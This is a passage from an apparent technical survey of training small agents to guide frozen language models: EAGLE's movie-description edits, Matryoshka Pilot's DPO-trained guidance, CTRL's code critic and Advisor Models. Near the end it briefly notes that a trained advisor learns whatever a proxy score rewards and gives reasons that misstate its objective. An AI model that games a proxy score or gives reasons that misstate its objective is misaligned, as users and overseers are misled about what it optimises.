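5. Add a comic sidekick.

The final version no longer includes Sidney or Ghostface. Former students of Blackwood College meet for a nostalgic weekend on Shadow Island, where a masked killer called The Shadow hunts them. Anya, a businesswoman, falls in love with Liam, a writer, and their friend Max makes jokes throughout.

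In round four, the agent mentions Anya and Liam, who aren't in the original description. The frozen model must have introduced them in an earlier rewrite, and the agent was responding to the revised text. Working in rounds lets the agent base its edits on earlier rewrites, which it couldn't do if all five edits were written in advance.

The instruction about screenings doesn't change the story, but it may have influenced the final text, which presents the weekend as nostalgic and lists nostalgia for the 1990s and early 2000s first among the reasons to like the movie. Similarly, the agent asked for a shorter movie when revising *Black Hawk Down*. A plot summary has no running time, so the frozen model wrote that the running time was streamlined. The encoder reads only the description, so claims like this can affect the score without changing the story.

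The agent also suggested a romance twice. Its input doesn't include its earlier instructions, so it may well repeat one if the current description doesn't make the earlier edit obvious. With *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it suggested more dynamic camera angles and editing in both the second and fourth rounds. With *The Amazing Spider-Man*, it suggested nearly the same marketing campaign twice in a row. TEMPERA gave its policy a list of past edits to prevent a similar problem. The input to EAGLE's agent also leaves out how many rounds remain.

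Some revisions keep much more of the original than others. *Toy Story 2* remains a story about Woody's kidnapping by a toy collector, with a long account of the collector's childhood added. *Forrest Gump* becomes a thriller about a traumatized special forces operative, and *Ice Age* loses its animals and becomes an Arctic expedition. The *Harry Potter* run ends with an unnamed figure running through a city to orchestral music, with hardly any plot. The requirement for a notably different plot in every round probably contributes to these changes, because it applies even when the instruction concerns only the camera.

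Later rewrites can also remove earlier edits. In the *Star Wars* run, the agent asked for a new mentor for Luke in round three and a new Jedi Master to train him in round four. Neither appears in the final description, which is almost entirely about Lando Calrissian, the subject of round five. The score depends only on the final description, so a removed edit can raise it only by leading to better later edits.

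### Candidate edits and the starting policy

The agent and the encoder are separately trained copies of Gemini Nano-2. The agent could write edit instructions from the start, but most of them might be similar or useless, so Tennenholtz and colleagues gave it many examples before any reinforcement learning.

Gemini Ultra wrote 100 candidate instructions for every movie. For 50 of these, the prompt contained only the movie's description. For the other 50, it also contained a randomly chosen user's profile and a request for changes that would suit that user. The prompt instructed Gemini to act as a producer, spread its ideas over the five categories and follow a worked example based on *Inception*. The example's suggestions include adding a rival team of dream thieves and shortening the running time.

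The candidates then served as training data for the reference policy, the starting version of the agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which ones it should imitate:

- The uniform version uses all 100 candidates for each movie.
- The best-next-step version uses only the candidate that leads to the best result after a single edit. (The main text defines "best" by the full utility, while the appendix mentions only the predicted rating.)
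- The G-optimal version uses ten candidates that together are good for exploring.

For the last two, the frozen model must carry out every candidate so that the encoder can embed the result. This requires 100,000 rewrites for every 1,000 movies before reinforcement learning begins.

The reference policy can write instructions that were never among the candidates, unlike TEMPERA's agent, which chooses from a set list. From the second round onward it has to write new ones, because no candidates exist for the revised description.

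The starting policy matters because EAGLE's KL penalty, with α = 0.1, keeps the agent close to that policy. If one edit in a single choice scores 0.2 higher than all the others, the best policy under the penalty multiplies that edit's relative weight by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. An edit that starts with a probability of 1% would then be used only 7% of the time, while one that starts at 10% would be used 45% of the time. The agent also has to try an edit before it can learn that the edit is good, and it will rarely try one that starts at 1%.

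A policy that imitates only the best next edit will seldom find combinations in which a weak edit sets up a good one. For example, moving a story to an island may look poor on its own, but it lets a later edit introduce a new cast. The uniform version's weakness is that it reproduces whatever Gemini wrote most often.

### G-optimal design

Language models repeat themselves, so 100 candidates may contain dozens of variations on one idea. G-optimal design is a method from statistics for choosing how often to try each option when some options are nearly the same.

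Suppose there are three candidate edits and the embeddings have two dimensions. The frozen model's output is random, so each edit gets the average embedding of the movies it produces:

| Edit | Average embedding | Weight if uniform | Value if uniform | Weight if two edits share | Value if two edits share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a car chase | (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1.51 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
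| Add a motorcycle chase | (1, 0.1) | 1/3 | 1.51 | 0 | 2.02 |
| Turn it into a musical | (0, 1) | 1/3 | 2.99 | 1/2 | 2.00 |

The two chases have almost the same effect. If the agent picks uniformly, it spends two thirds of its attempts on chases and only one third on the musical.

The values in the table measure how uncertain one would be about each edit. Let q be the set of weights and z the embedding of an edit. The calculation first forms the matrix

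Σ(q) = average of z zᵀ, weighted by q

which records how heavily the attempts cover each direction. The value for an edit is then zᵀ Σ(q)⁻¹ z. Taking the inverse makes the value large for an edit that points in a direction with little coverage. With uniform weights,

Σ = ⅓ × [ 2, 0.1 ; 0.1, 1.01 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the musical, this gives 3 × 2 / 2.01, or about 2.99. With half the weight on the car chase and half on the musical, Σ is simply ½ in each direction. The car chase and the musical both get 2, and the motorcycle chase gets 2 × (1 + 0.01) = 2.02.

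A G-optimal design is the set of weights with the smallest worst value. In this example, it lowers the worst value from 2.99 under uniform choice to 2.02. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) explains that if scores depend linearly on the embedding and one estimates that relationship from noisy attempts, the worst value is proportional to the variance of the least certain estimate. Uniform choice would therefore need nearly 50% more attempts to be as sure about the musical as the G-optimal design is about its least certain edit.

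Near-duplicate edits then no longer crowd out a rare direction. The effect is much larger with longer lists. If 99 of 100 candidates were chases and one was the musical, the worst value would be about 100 under uniform choice and close to 2 under an even split between the two ideas.

The lowest possible worst-case value in the example is exactly 2. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum equals the number of dimensions if the options together cover every dimension, a theorem that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) restates. Giving each chase about a quarter of the weight and the musical about half achieves this minimum. Leaving out the motorcycle chase raises the value by only 0.02.

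Tennenholtz and colleagues took the idea from *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022). In a contextual bandit problem, an agent makes a single choice and then receives a reward, as when it picks a news article to show a reader. Zhu and colleagues point out that many general-purpose methods perform worse when some options are duplicated. Their simplest algorithm usually takes the option with the highest predicted reward and otherwise draws from a G-optimal design. They prove that its losses from imperfect choices depend on the number of dimensions rather than the number of options.

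That proof requires the expected reward to be linear in the option's embedding. The dot product in EAGLE's utility is linear, but the distances to the nearest movies are not, and EAGLE makes five choices in a row instead of one. The proof's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to EAGLE, although EAGLE uses the same method. The design is also myopic, since it is based only on where each edit leads in one step from the original description.

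It isn't entirely clear what EAGLE's version computes. The procedure draws ten of the 100 candidates at random and redraws until their worst value is below the number of dimensions. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that this took at most ten draws for most movies. But by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, no design that covers every dimension can get below that number, and only an optimal one can equal it. Even the sensible choice in the example above, with a value of 2.02, would fail. The check used in practice must therefore have been looser than the definition. One possible reason is that ten edits can span at most ten dimensions. If the embeddings had more, Σ would have no inverse, and the calculation would need a workaround that could easily lower the values.

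*Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the usual method, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the weights rather than relying on luck. It gets within a factor of two of the ideal value, using a number of options that grows only slightly faster than the number of dimensions. EAGLE's ten edits may still be more varied than the full 100. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that the agent that started from them scored higher than the agents that started from the uniform and best-next-step versions. This supports the selection procedure as EAGLE used it, but is weaker evidence for G-optimal design itself.

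### Training with one score per run

Once it has a reference policy, the agent practices on the full five-round task. EAGLE trains it with REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, and a second network that predicts the final score from the current description. The prediction serves as the baseline and helps divide the credit among the five edits. Suppose the prediction is 0.50 for the original description, then 0.55, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.63 after the first four rounds, and the actual final score is 0.70. The changes are +0.05, −0.03, +0.08, +0.03 and +0.07. They add up to 0.20, which is the final score minus the first prediction. TEMPERA's score differences add up in the same way.

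TEMPERA computes a real score after every edit, while EAGLE relies on predictions for all but the last edit. If the predictions are poor, an edit can get credit it doesn't deserve. To reduce this problem, EAGLE uses generalized advantage estimation, which credits each edit with its own change plus a shrinking share of the changes that follow. An edit that looks bad at first but makes the next one possible can still get some credit for the improvement.

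The main text of the EAGLE paper names Gemini Ultra as the frozen model for training, but according to the appendix, all but one of the training runs used the smaller Gemini Pro, and the tests used Ultra. Most of the trained agents therefore had to steer a different frozen model in the tests from the one they had practiced with.

Training took 30,000 steps. The agent is small enough to train on a single A100, a data-center graphics chip, but Tennenholtz and colleagues used the equivalent of 16, along with 16 copies of the frozen model running in parallel. Each version of the agent still took five to seven days to train. Much of that time was probably spent generating text, since each run requires five new plots and ten new lists of reasons.

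### What the edits cannot reach

An ideal set of edits would let the agent get from any movie to any point on the manifold, or very near it, within five rounds. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this coverage, and they don't claim that their edits achieve it.

Coverage can fail because the candidates are too narrow. If none of the 100 suggests a musical, the reference policy will rarely propose one, and the KL penalty will discourage the agent from doing so more often. G-optimal design can give more weight to a rare suggestion, but it can't add a missing one. More candidates, suggestions from experts or differently worded prompts might help.

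The agent can also fail because no instruction would work. A direction in the embedding space reflects a pattern in people's ratings, which might come from a movie's age, its stars or how widely it was shown. The agent can prompt for a nostalgic tone, but it can't give people childhood memories of a new movie. In other cases, a suitable instruction might exist in principle, but the frozen model can't follow it or always returns to its usual kind of plot. Training the agent further wouldn't help with either problem.

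An ELM doesn't have this limitation because it can start from any point, though there may be no sensible description of that point. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might work best, but they don't specify how. For instance, an ELM could write a rough description of a distant point, and EAGLE's agent could then revise it using scores from the encoder.

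## Matryoshka Pilot and CTRL: guidance and criticism over several turns

Matryoshka Pilot applies an arrangement like EAGLE's to tasks that mostly have right answers. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Matryoshka Pilot*, the final version of the Matryoshka preprint, again treat the frozen model as an environment. Their agent, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, writes guidance that the frozen model reads along with the question. The form depends on the task:

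- For math word problems, the agent breaks the question into smaller ones.
- For household chores in a text-based simulator, it writes a high-level plan.
- For personalization, it summarizes what a user has written or chosen in the past.

CTRL's agent acts later than Matryoshka Pilot's, after the frozen model has answered. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to criticize computer programs so that the frozen model can fix them. Both systems can exchange several turns with the frozen model.

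### From failed attempts to preference pairs

Matryoshka Pilot's agent first learns to imitate examples of guidance written by GPT-3.5. Asawa and colleagues object that training an agent shouldn't require expert examples.

The agent then practices. Suppose the chore is to look at a bowl under a desk lamp, and the agent's first plan is to find the lamp and turn it on. The frozen model carries out the plan and fails because it never picks up the bowl. The agent reads the chore, its own plan and the record of what happened, then writes a second plan, which works: find the bowl, pick it up, find the lamp and turn it on.

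Li and colleagues collect several runs for each question, with some randomness so that the guidance varies. They then form preference pairs by matching a successful run with a failed run on the same question. If all the runs on a question succeed or all fail, it produces no pairs, much as a group of equal scores has zero advantages in GRPO.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the agent on these pairs. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each action's probability is its reference probability times exp(score/α), rescaled. Solving that formula for the score gives

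score = α · log( π(g | x) / π_ref(g | x) ) + a constant for the question

where x is the question and g is the guidance. The agent's own probabilities therefore imply a score for any guidance it might write. In a comparison of two pieces of guidance for the same question, the constant cancels.

DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one over the other is σ(difference in scores), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some rating systems for games. The loss for a pair with successful guidance g⁺ and failed guidance g⁻ is

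L = −log σ( α · [ log( π(g⁺ | x) / π_ref(g⁺ | x) ) − log( π(g⁻ | x) / π_ref(g⁻ | x) ) ] )

Suppose the reference policy gives the good desk-lamp plan a log probability of −20 and the bad one −18, making it about seven times as likely to write the bad plan. The agent starts training equal to the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

Suppose training moves the log probabilities to −18 for the good plan and −19 for the bad one. The good plan has gained 2 and the bad plan has lost 1, a difference of 3. With α = 0.5, the loss is −log σ(1.5), or 0.20, and the agent is 2.7 times as likely to write the good plan as the bad one. The pair also has less influence on further training, because the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18.

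The loss depends only on the difference. If the good plan fell to −21 and the bad one to −24, the loss would be even lower, at 0.08, although the agent would write the good plan less often than when it started. It would write other things more often, and those might or might not work.

As in policy-gradient training, the frozen model can stay closed. Its responses have the same probability under the new agent and the reference policy, so these probabilities cancel in the ratios.

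DPO can also reuse old pairs without any new calls to the frozen model. In each new cycle, Li and colleagues collect runs with the latest agent, add them to the old ones and train again. The latest agent also becomes the new reference policy, so the penalty limits the change within each cycle, but the total change can be larger.

The outcome of a run depends partly on luck. The frozen model may fail to carry out a good plan, and DPO will then train the agent away from that plan. Running each plan several times would make the labels more reliable but would require more model calls.

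### Results in reasoning, planning and personalization

In the preprint, Li and colleagues report average gains of 3.19 points in reasoning, 7.46 in planning and 5.82 in personalization. The abstract of the final version leaves these averages out. A summary of the final *Matryoshka Pilot* paper gives the following results, as percentages of correct answers or completed chores:

| Task | Frozen model | Basic method | Stronger baseline | Trained agent |
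| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school math) | GPT-3.5 | 80.9 | 86.4 | 93.1 |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | GPT-3.5 | 40.6 | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | GPT-3.5 | 47.8 | 88.1 | 96.3 |
| LaMP-1 (which paper an author would cite) | GPT-4o-mini | 51.4 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| LaMP-2N (news categories) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| LaMP-2M (movie tags) | GPT-4o-mini | 41.3 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

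In math, the simpler baseline has the frozen model reason step by step. The stronger one, PAL with self-debugging, has it write a program that computes the answer and fix the program if it crashes. In ALFWorld, the simpler baseline is ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the stronger one is AdaPlanner, which revises its plan when a step goes wrong. In LaMP, the simpler baseline uses the frozen model without the user's history, and the stronger one gives it four relevant items retrieved from that history.

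The 7.46-point lead in planning comes from the preprint, where Matryoshka Pilot scores 95.52% and AdaPlanner 88.06%. In the final version, Matryoshka Pilot scores 96.27%, which raises the lead to 8.21 points. ALFWorld's usual test has 134 tasks, so Matryoshka Pilot's two scores differ by one task.

The other two averages are harder to match to the later figures. With GPT-3.5, the leads in math are 6.7 and 6.0 points, about double the preprint's average. That average may include results for GPT-4o-mini, which Li and colleagues also tested on math and which has less room for improvement. In personalization, the three leads over retrieval average only 2.1 points, well below 5.82. The agent was slightly worse than retrieval at predicting users' product ratings, with an average error of 0.277 stars against 0.272, but better at writing headlines in a user's style.

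The ALFWorld results also show how much the training contributed. With an untrained agent, the frozen model completed 81.3% of the chores, fewer than with AdaPlanner. Training the agent to imitate GPT-3.5's guidance raised this to 88.1%, level with AdaPlanner. The first cycle of DPO raised it to 94.8% and the second to 96.3%. The lead over AdaPlanner therefore came from DPO, not from simply having a second model write plans.

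### CTRL: training a critic on the results of its criticism

CTRL's critic and its frozen model both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion weights. The critic reads a programming problem and the frozen model's program, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Its instructions tell it not to write the solution itself. The frozen model then revises the program. In use, this repeats until the critic judges the program "correct" or the process reaches the maximum number of rounds.

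The scorer is a set of tests for each problem, which run the program and compare its output with the expected output. The tests are available only during training, so afterward the critic has to find mistakes by reading the code.

The first training stage teaches the critic to write as if it had seen the test results. Xie and colleagues give the untrained critic a hint based on those results and instruct it not to mention the hint in its criticism. If the program fails only some tests, the hint contains the input, the expected output and the actual output. If the program crashes, the hint contains the error message. If it fails every test, the hint is a recommendation to start again, and if it passes, the hint is a recommendation to give brief praise. Xie and colleagues discard any criticism that mentions the hint, then fine-tune the critic to produce the remaining criticism without it.

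This made the critic better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, rose from 61.2 to 68.6, averaged over the two kinds of program. But the revised programs were no better than with the untrained critic, because the new critic's feedback also led the frozen model to replace many correct programs with incorrect ones.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic writes eight criticisms of the same program, and the frozen model makes one revision from each. A criticism scores 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. When the original program is already correct, the critic earns the reward by leaving it intact, so the score also discourages harmful advice.

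Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but the network that predicts scores was unstable. They suggest that a criticism's value is hard to predict from part of the text because it depends on the whole. EAGLE also uses a network to predict scores, but from complete descriptions.

CTRL rewards the critic's correct verdicts only indirectly, and its second stage barely improved them, raising F1 from 68.6 to 69.1. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses the same kind of reward but adds an earlier stage that rewards correct verdicts directly. Its second stage then rewards successful revisions while keeping the verdicts accurate. With a model of 7 billion weights, *Critique-RL* reports gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task it trained on and 5.70% on others.

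### What successive revisions fix and break

The clearest results come from CodeContests, a set of difficult problems from programming competitions. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% of them on its first attempt. The table compares the final programs with those first attempts, averaged over five runs:

| Critic | Revisions | Correct at the end (%) | Wrong programs fixed (% of all) | Correct programs broken (% of all) |
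| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1 | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained | up to 5 | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | up to 5 | 12.48 | 7.03 | 2.42 |
| CTRL, first stage only | 1 | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL | up to 2 | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| CTRL | up to 3 | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| CTRL | up to 5 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

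After one revision, the trained critic and an untrained critic that could see the test results both reached 11.76%. The frozen model reached only 8.97% when given the raw test results without a critic. However, the untrained critic with test results broke no correct programs, so running a program is still a more reliable way to recognize that it is correct than reading its code.

The last column understates how often revision breaks correct programs. Xie and colleagues define its figures as shares of the initially correct programs, but they only add up as shares of all programs: 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76. Only 7.88% of programs were correct to begin with, so a figure of 0.85% means that about one correct program in nine broke. With the untrained critic, almost a quarter of them broke in one revision and 31% over five. With the critic from the first stage, 38% broke. The trained critic's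 losses did not grow with more revisions.

Gains shrink quickly over successive revisions. The first adds 3.9 points, the second 2.4, the third 1.0, and the fourth and fifth about half a point each. Xie and colleagues model revision as a Markov chain, in which each revision has a constant chance of correcting a wrong program and a constant chance of preserving a correct one. The first revision corrected 5.1% of the wrong programs and preserved 89% of the correct ones. If those rates held, 22% of programs would be correct after five revisions, but the actual figure is 16.2%. The remaining problems are probably harder than average, and a wrong program that the critic calls correct gets no further revision.

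On easier benchmarks, revisions after the first added little. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent problems, rose from 30.5% with no revision to 33.2% after one and 33.4% after five. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises, the corresponding scores were 77.8%, 78.8% and 78.7%.

The trained critic's feedback also leads to bigger changes. The similarity between the original and revised programs averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the untrained critic. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, up from 10.5% without revision, although more programs passed overall. Xie and colleagues attribute the extra timeouts to more comprehensive solutions, but some of the advice may simply favor slow methods. In one of their examples, a program counts the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. It counts the two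 kinds separately and adds them, so substrings of both kinds count twice. The critic's feedback identifies the overlap but recommends nested loops that check every substring, rather than subtracting the duplicates.

### Helping a stronger model

Xie and colleagues also used the trained critic with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that solved 20.6% of CodeContests on its own. With the critic, it solved 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after up to five. When GPT-4o criticized its own programs five times, it still solved 20.6%, and with the untrained Qwen critic it solved 19.5%. The trained critic helped a model much better than itself at these problems, without any training on that model's programs.

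On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic helped GPT-4o the least. After up to five revisions, GPT-4o's score rose from 32.3% to 34.1% with the trained critic, 35.2% with its own criticism and 35.5% with the untrained critic. On MBPP+, it gained 0.3 points with the trained critic and lost about one point or more with the others. GPT-4o was hardly stronger than Qwen2.5-Coder on either benchmark, so CodeContests is the only benchmark here that really tests whether a weaker critic can help a stronger model.

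An earlier experiment, in which untrained critics had access to test results, gave mixed evidence on the effect of critic size. A critic with 7 billion weights did not change the score of a frozen model with 32 billion, and it lowered the score of one with 14 billion by 9% in relative terms. But a critic with 14 billion weights raised the 32-billion model's score by 30%. Xie and colleagues conclude that critics weaker than the frozen model usually do harm, but only one of these three results fits that conclusion.

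Matryoshka Pilot's agent also works with other frozen models. Li and colleagues trained it on personalization with GPT-4o-mini and then used it with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash without further training.

### Training compared with trying again

Matryoshka Pilot uses repeated guidance mainly to collect training data. In use, when an attempt fails, the frozen model reflects on what went wrong and tries again, up to six times, but the agent doesn't revise its guidance. These retries add little on ALFWorld, where the preprint reports a success rate above 95% with one try and 97% with eight. Training the agent raised the rate more, from 81.3% to 95.5%. This comparison somewhat disadvantages retrying, since the trained agent fails only about six of the 134 chores, which leaves retries little room to help.

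CTRL does the reverse, training the critic on single revisions and applying it over several in a row at test time. On CodeContests, these revisions gain 8.4 points in total over the first attempt, and slightly more than half of that gain comes after the first revision. Five revisions with the untrained critic gain 1.3 points, so retrying without a trained critic accounts for about a sixth of the total. On LiveCodeBench and MBPP+, the frozen model scores lower after five revisions with the untrained critic than it does with no revision.

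Instead of revising a program, the frozen model could write several new ones from scratch, with the critic's verdicts used to choose among them. Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches only in a simulation, where revision did better. But the simulation's assumptions favor revision. Even its weak critic had a 15% chance of fixing a wrong program, three times the trained critic's actual rate on CodeContests, while a fresh program had a 10% chance of being correct, close to the real 7.9%. It therefore remains unclear whether five rounds of criticism beat five fresh attempts.

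## Advisor Models: advice written for each question

Asawa and colleagues at UC Berkeley built Advisor Models, which trains an agent called the advisor using only scores for the frozen model's final output. The advisor starts as an open model, usually with 7 or 8 billion weights. It doesn't go through an initial imitation stage, whereas Matryoshka Pilot's agent first imitated GPT-3.5 and CTRL's critic first imitated criticism based on test results. Asawa and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025 and presented a version with more experiments at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

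### When the advice arrives

For translation and for matching users' preferences, the advisor writes its advice before the frozen model answers.

For tax calculations, the advisor reads the frozen model's first attempt and gives advice, which the frozen model uses to revise its answer. The advisor learned this task better when it could check existing work instead of advising from scratch. This method requires a second call to the frozen model for every question, though in training the first attempts can be produced once and reused.

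Fixing a software bug takes many actions, such as opening files and running tests. After every five actions, the advisor reads what the frozen model did and what happened, then writes new advice. More frequent advice would have more influence but slow down training.

Asawa and colleagues also tried giving advice only when the frozen model requested it, but leading models rarely did. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, had more success with Caddie, an advisor that the frozen model can call as a tool. When a model called Caddie, it usually did so only once per task.

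### Training from one score

Suppose the advisor writes eight pieces of advice on the same tax case, and the frozen model calculates the correct tax bill with three of them. Those three score 1 and the other five score 0, for an average of 0.375. GRPO gives each successful piece an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others −0.77. The advisor becomes more likely to write advice like the successful pieces, without being shown an example of good advice or the correct bill.

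As with Matryoshka Pilot, the score for a single attempt depends partly on luck. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging several answers for each piece of advice but found it too expensive. Averaging may not be necessary, since Polezhaev and colleagues found that final performance was similar with one run per piece of advice and with five.

Like EAGLE's agent, the software advisor may write advice several times before it gets a score, so it is hard to tell how much each piece of advice affected the score. Caddie's training reduces this problem by stopping the frozen model at a random point and having the advisor write 16 pieces of advice for that point. The frozen model then finishes the task once with each. All 16 runs are identical up to that point, so the advice accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

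### Taxes, Kalamang and software bugs

The table shows results from the ICML version, both for the frozen models used in training and for others.

| Task | Frozen model | Used in training? | Alone | With trained advisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax calculation (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | no | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang to English (chrF, out of 100) | GPT-4o mini | yes | 33.1 | 45.8 |
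| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | no | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | no | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software bugs (average steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | no | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | no | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The tax questions come from the RuleArena benchmark. Each prompt contains a person's income, investments and filing status, along with the full filing instructions. The advisor was Qwen3-8B, with 75 cases for training and only 25 for testing, so one case is worth four percentage points. All the tax scores are multiples of 0.8, which is what one would expect from averaging five runs. That evens out the models' randomness, but they are still the same 25 cases. GPT-4.1 mini gained three correct answers per run and GPT-5.2 gained between four and five. The improvement is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. (The abstract on the conference website, in which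 Asawa and colleagues report a 71% improvement for GPT-5, has an older figure.)

Kalamang has so little written material that models have to learn it largely from one book. The prompt includes a passage, along with similar words and phrases from the book. Asawa and colleagues used 200 passages for training and 50 for testing, and scored translations by chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters match a reference translation. A human scored 51.6. GPT-5 alone scored higher than GPT-4o mini with the advisor, and adding the advisor raised GPT-5's score by only 1.6 points.

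One possible reason is that the advisor itself was translating. In the preprint's experiments on math, Kalamang and taxes, the frozen model often copied the advisor's text word for word. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that copying can be the best strategy when the score depends only on the final answer and the task needs no tools. An advisor that writes good translations would help a weak translator a lot and a strong one very little. But copying can't fully explain the tax results, because GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4.1 mini with the same advisor.

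The software problems all concern Tenacity, a Python library for retrying operations that fail. A run scores 0 if it doesn't fix the bug. Otherwise its score is

0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40

so a fix in 20 steps scores 0.75 and a fix in 10 scores 0.875. Before training, the advisor responded to one bug report with a four-part plan and sample code. After training, it recommended a single command to search the code for the word "statistics". GPT-5 fixed about as many bugs with the advisor as without it (79.6% and 78.4%) while taking one step fewer. Because all the problems come from one library, some of the savings may depend on what the advisor learned about that library's code.

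The abstract reports that the advisor reduced Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%, but a drop from 31.7 steps to 26.3 is 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started at 19.1 steps and used 4.7 fewer with the advisor.

### Learning preferences from a score

In another set of tests, the frozen model writes reviews of books, movies and TV shows for named users, each of whom prefers a certain length. Neither the advisor nor the frozen model gets this information. The score is

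1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

Matei, for example, prefers reviews of 10 words. Suppose the advisor makes four attempts at advice for Matei, suggesting different lengths, and the frozen model follows them exactly:

| Length of review | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words | 0.02 | −0.96 |
| 300 words | 0.03 | −0.77 |
| 100 words | 0.10 | +0.16 |
| 50 words | 0.20 | +1.57 |

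Even the best review is five times too long, but the advisor becomes more likely to suggest short reviews when it sees Matei's name. Later attempts will then include shorter reviews, and the process repeats. In the actual experiment, the advisor recommended 500–600 words for Matei at first and 8–10 by the end. For Alex, who prefers 1,000 words, it went from three or four sentences to 1,000 words. The advisor's weights now store these preferences.

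Asawa and colleagues ran two similar tests, one on reading level and one on worked math solutions. In the math test, each student likes or dislikes solutions that ask the reader questions, and likes or dislikes seeing several methods. A language model judged whether the text met these preferences. The frozen model was GPT-4o mini and the advisor was Qwen2.5-7B. The review tasks used 450 prompts for training and 50 for testing, and the math task used 400 and 100. The trained advisor scored 0.94 out of 1 on length, 99.6% on reading level and 0.948 out of 1 on math solutions.

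In the preprint, GPT-4o mini alone scored about 0.47, 58% and 0.42. GEPA rewrites prompts after a language model reads about failures, and its static prompts did no better within the margin of error. The ICML version adds a method that writes a profile of each user from samples, but this helped slightly at best.

A static prompt could contain this information by listing every user's preference. Asawa and colleagues tested such a list, and the advisor still did better. With the list, the frozen model has to find the right entry and then follow it, whereas the advisor gives it only the relevant instruction, in wording that training has adapted to that model. With 100 users, the list scored 0.63 for length, barely above the 0.62 for no advice, while the advisor scored 0.85. A prompt containing only the current user's entry would be a stronger baseline than the full list.

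The advisor's own prompt included an instruction to think about length, which was a strong clue. Without the clue, the advisor scored 0.749 after five passes through the training data and 0.941 after 20. It could learn that length mattered without the clue, as long as some of its early advice happened to mention length.

The advisor can learn a preference that nobody has put into words, but it needs scores for many outputs. The 100-user test made 10 passes over 10 training prompts per user, with eight attempts at each prompt per pass. That comes to 800 scored reviews per user, and the original test used 4.5 times as many. Few people would rate 800 reviews, so a practical system would need an automatic substitute for the user's judgment. The substitute was easy to build in these tests because the experimenters had chosen the preferences themselves.

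The advisor learns whatever the substitute score rewards. The length formula, for instance, gives at least 0.5 to any review that is too short, but 0.1 to one that is ten times too long. A one-word review for every user would therefore score higher than GPT-4o mini did on its own. Whoever sets the score decides what the system treats as a user's wishes, and could reward something the user never wanted without telling the user or the company that runs the frozen model.

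Reading the advice would reveal some of this, but the reasons in it can be wrong. After training, the advisor justified Alex's 1,000 words by a "preference for detailed analysis", although the score measured only the number of words.

### When advice does harm

Before training, the tax advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. In the preprint, Asawa and colleagues described the first attempt as a protection against harmful advice, but it evidently wasn't enough here. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with newer models. Advice from an untrained Qwen3-8B lowered the average scores of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both of the paper's benchmarks. On BFCL-v3, which tests the use of software tools over several turns, Gemini's score fell from 57.8% to 56.1%.

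Advice from a stronger model can also lower accuracy. Polezhaev and colleagues tested Kimi K3, a large 2026 model, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. It answered 38.6% correctly alone, 30.2% with advice from another copy of itself, and 51.0% with advice from Caddie, a trained advisor with 4 billion weights. Kimi K3's advice did help the much weaker Qwen3-4B, raising its accuracy from 21.6% to 29.1%. The effect of advice seems to depend on the model that receives it as well as the model that writes it.

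Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, argue that advice helps only if the frozen model can carry it out. For a question s and a strategy z, they define q(s, z) as the probability that the frozen model executes the strategy successfully. The average over the strategies that the agent writes is its executability:

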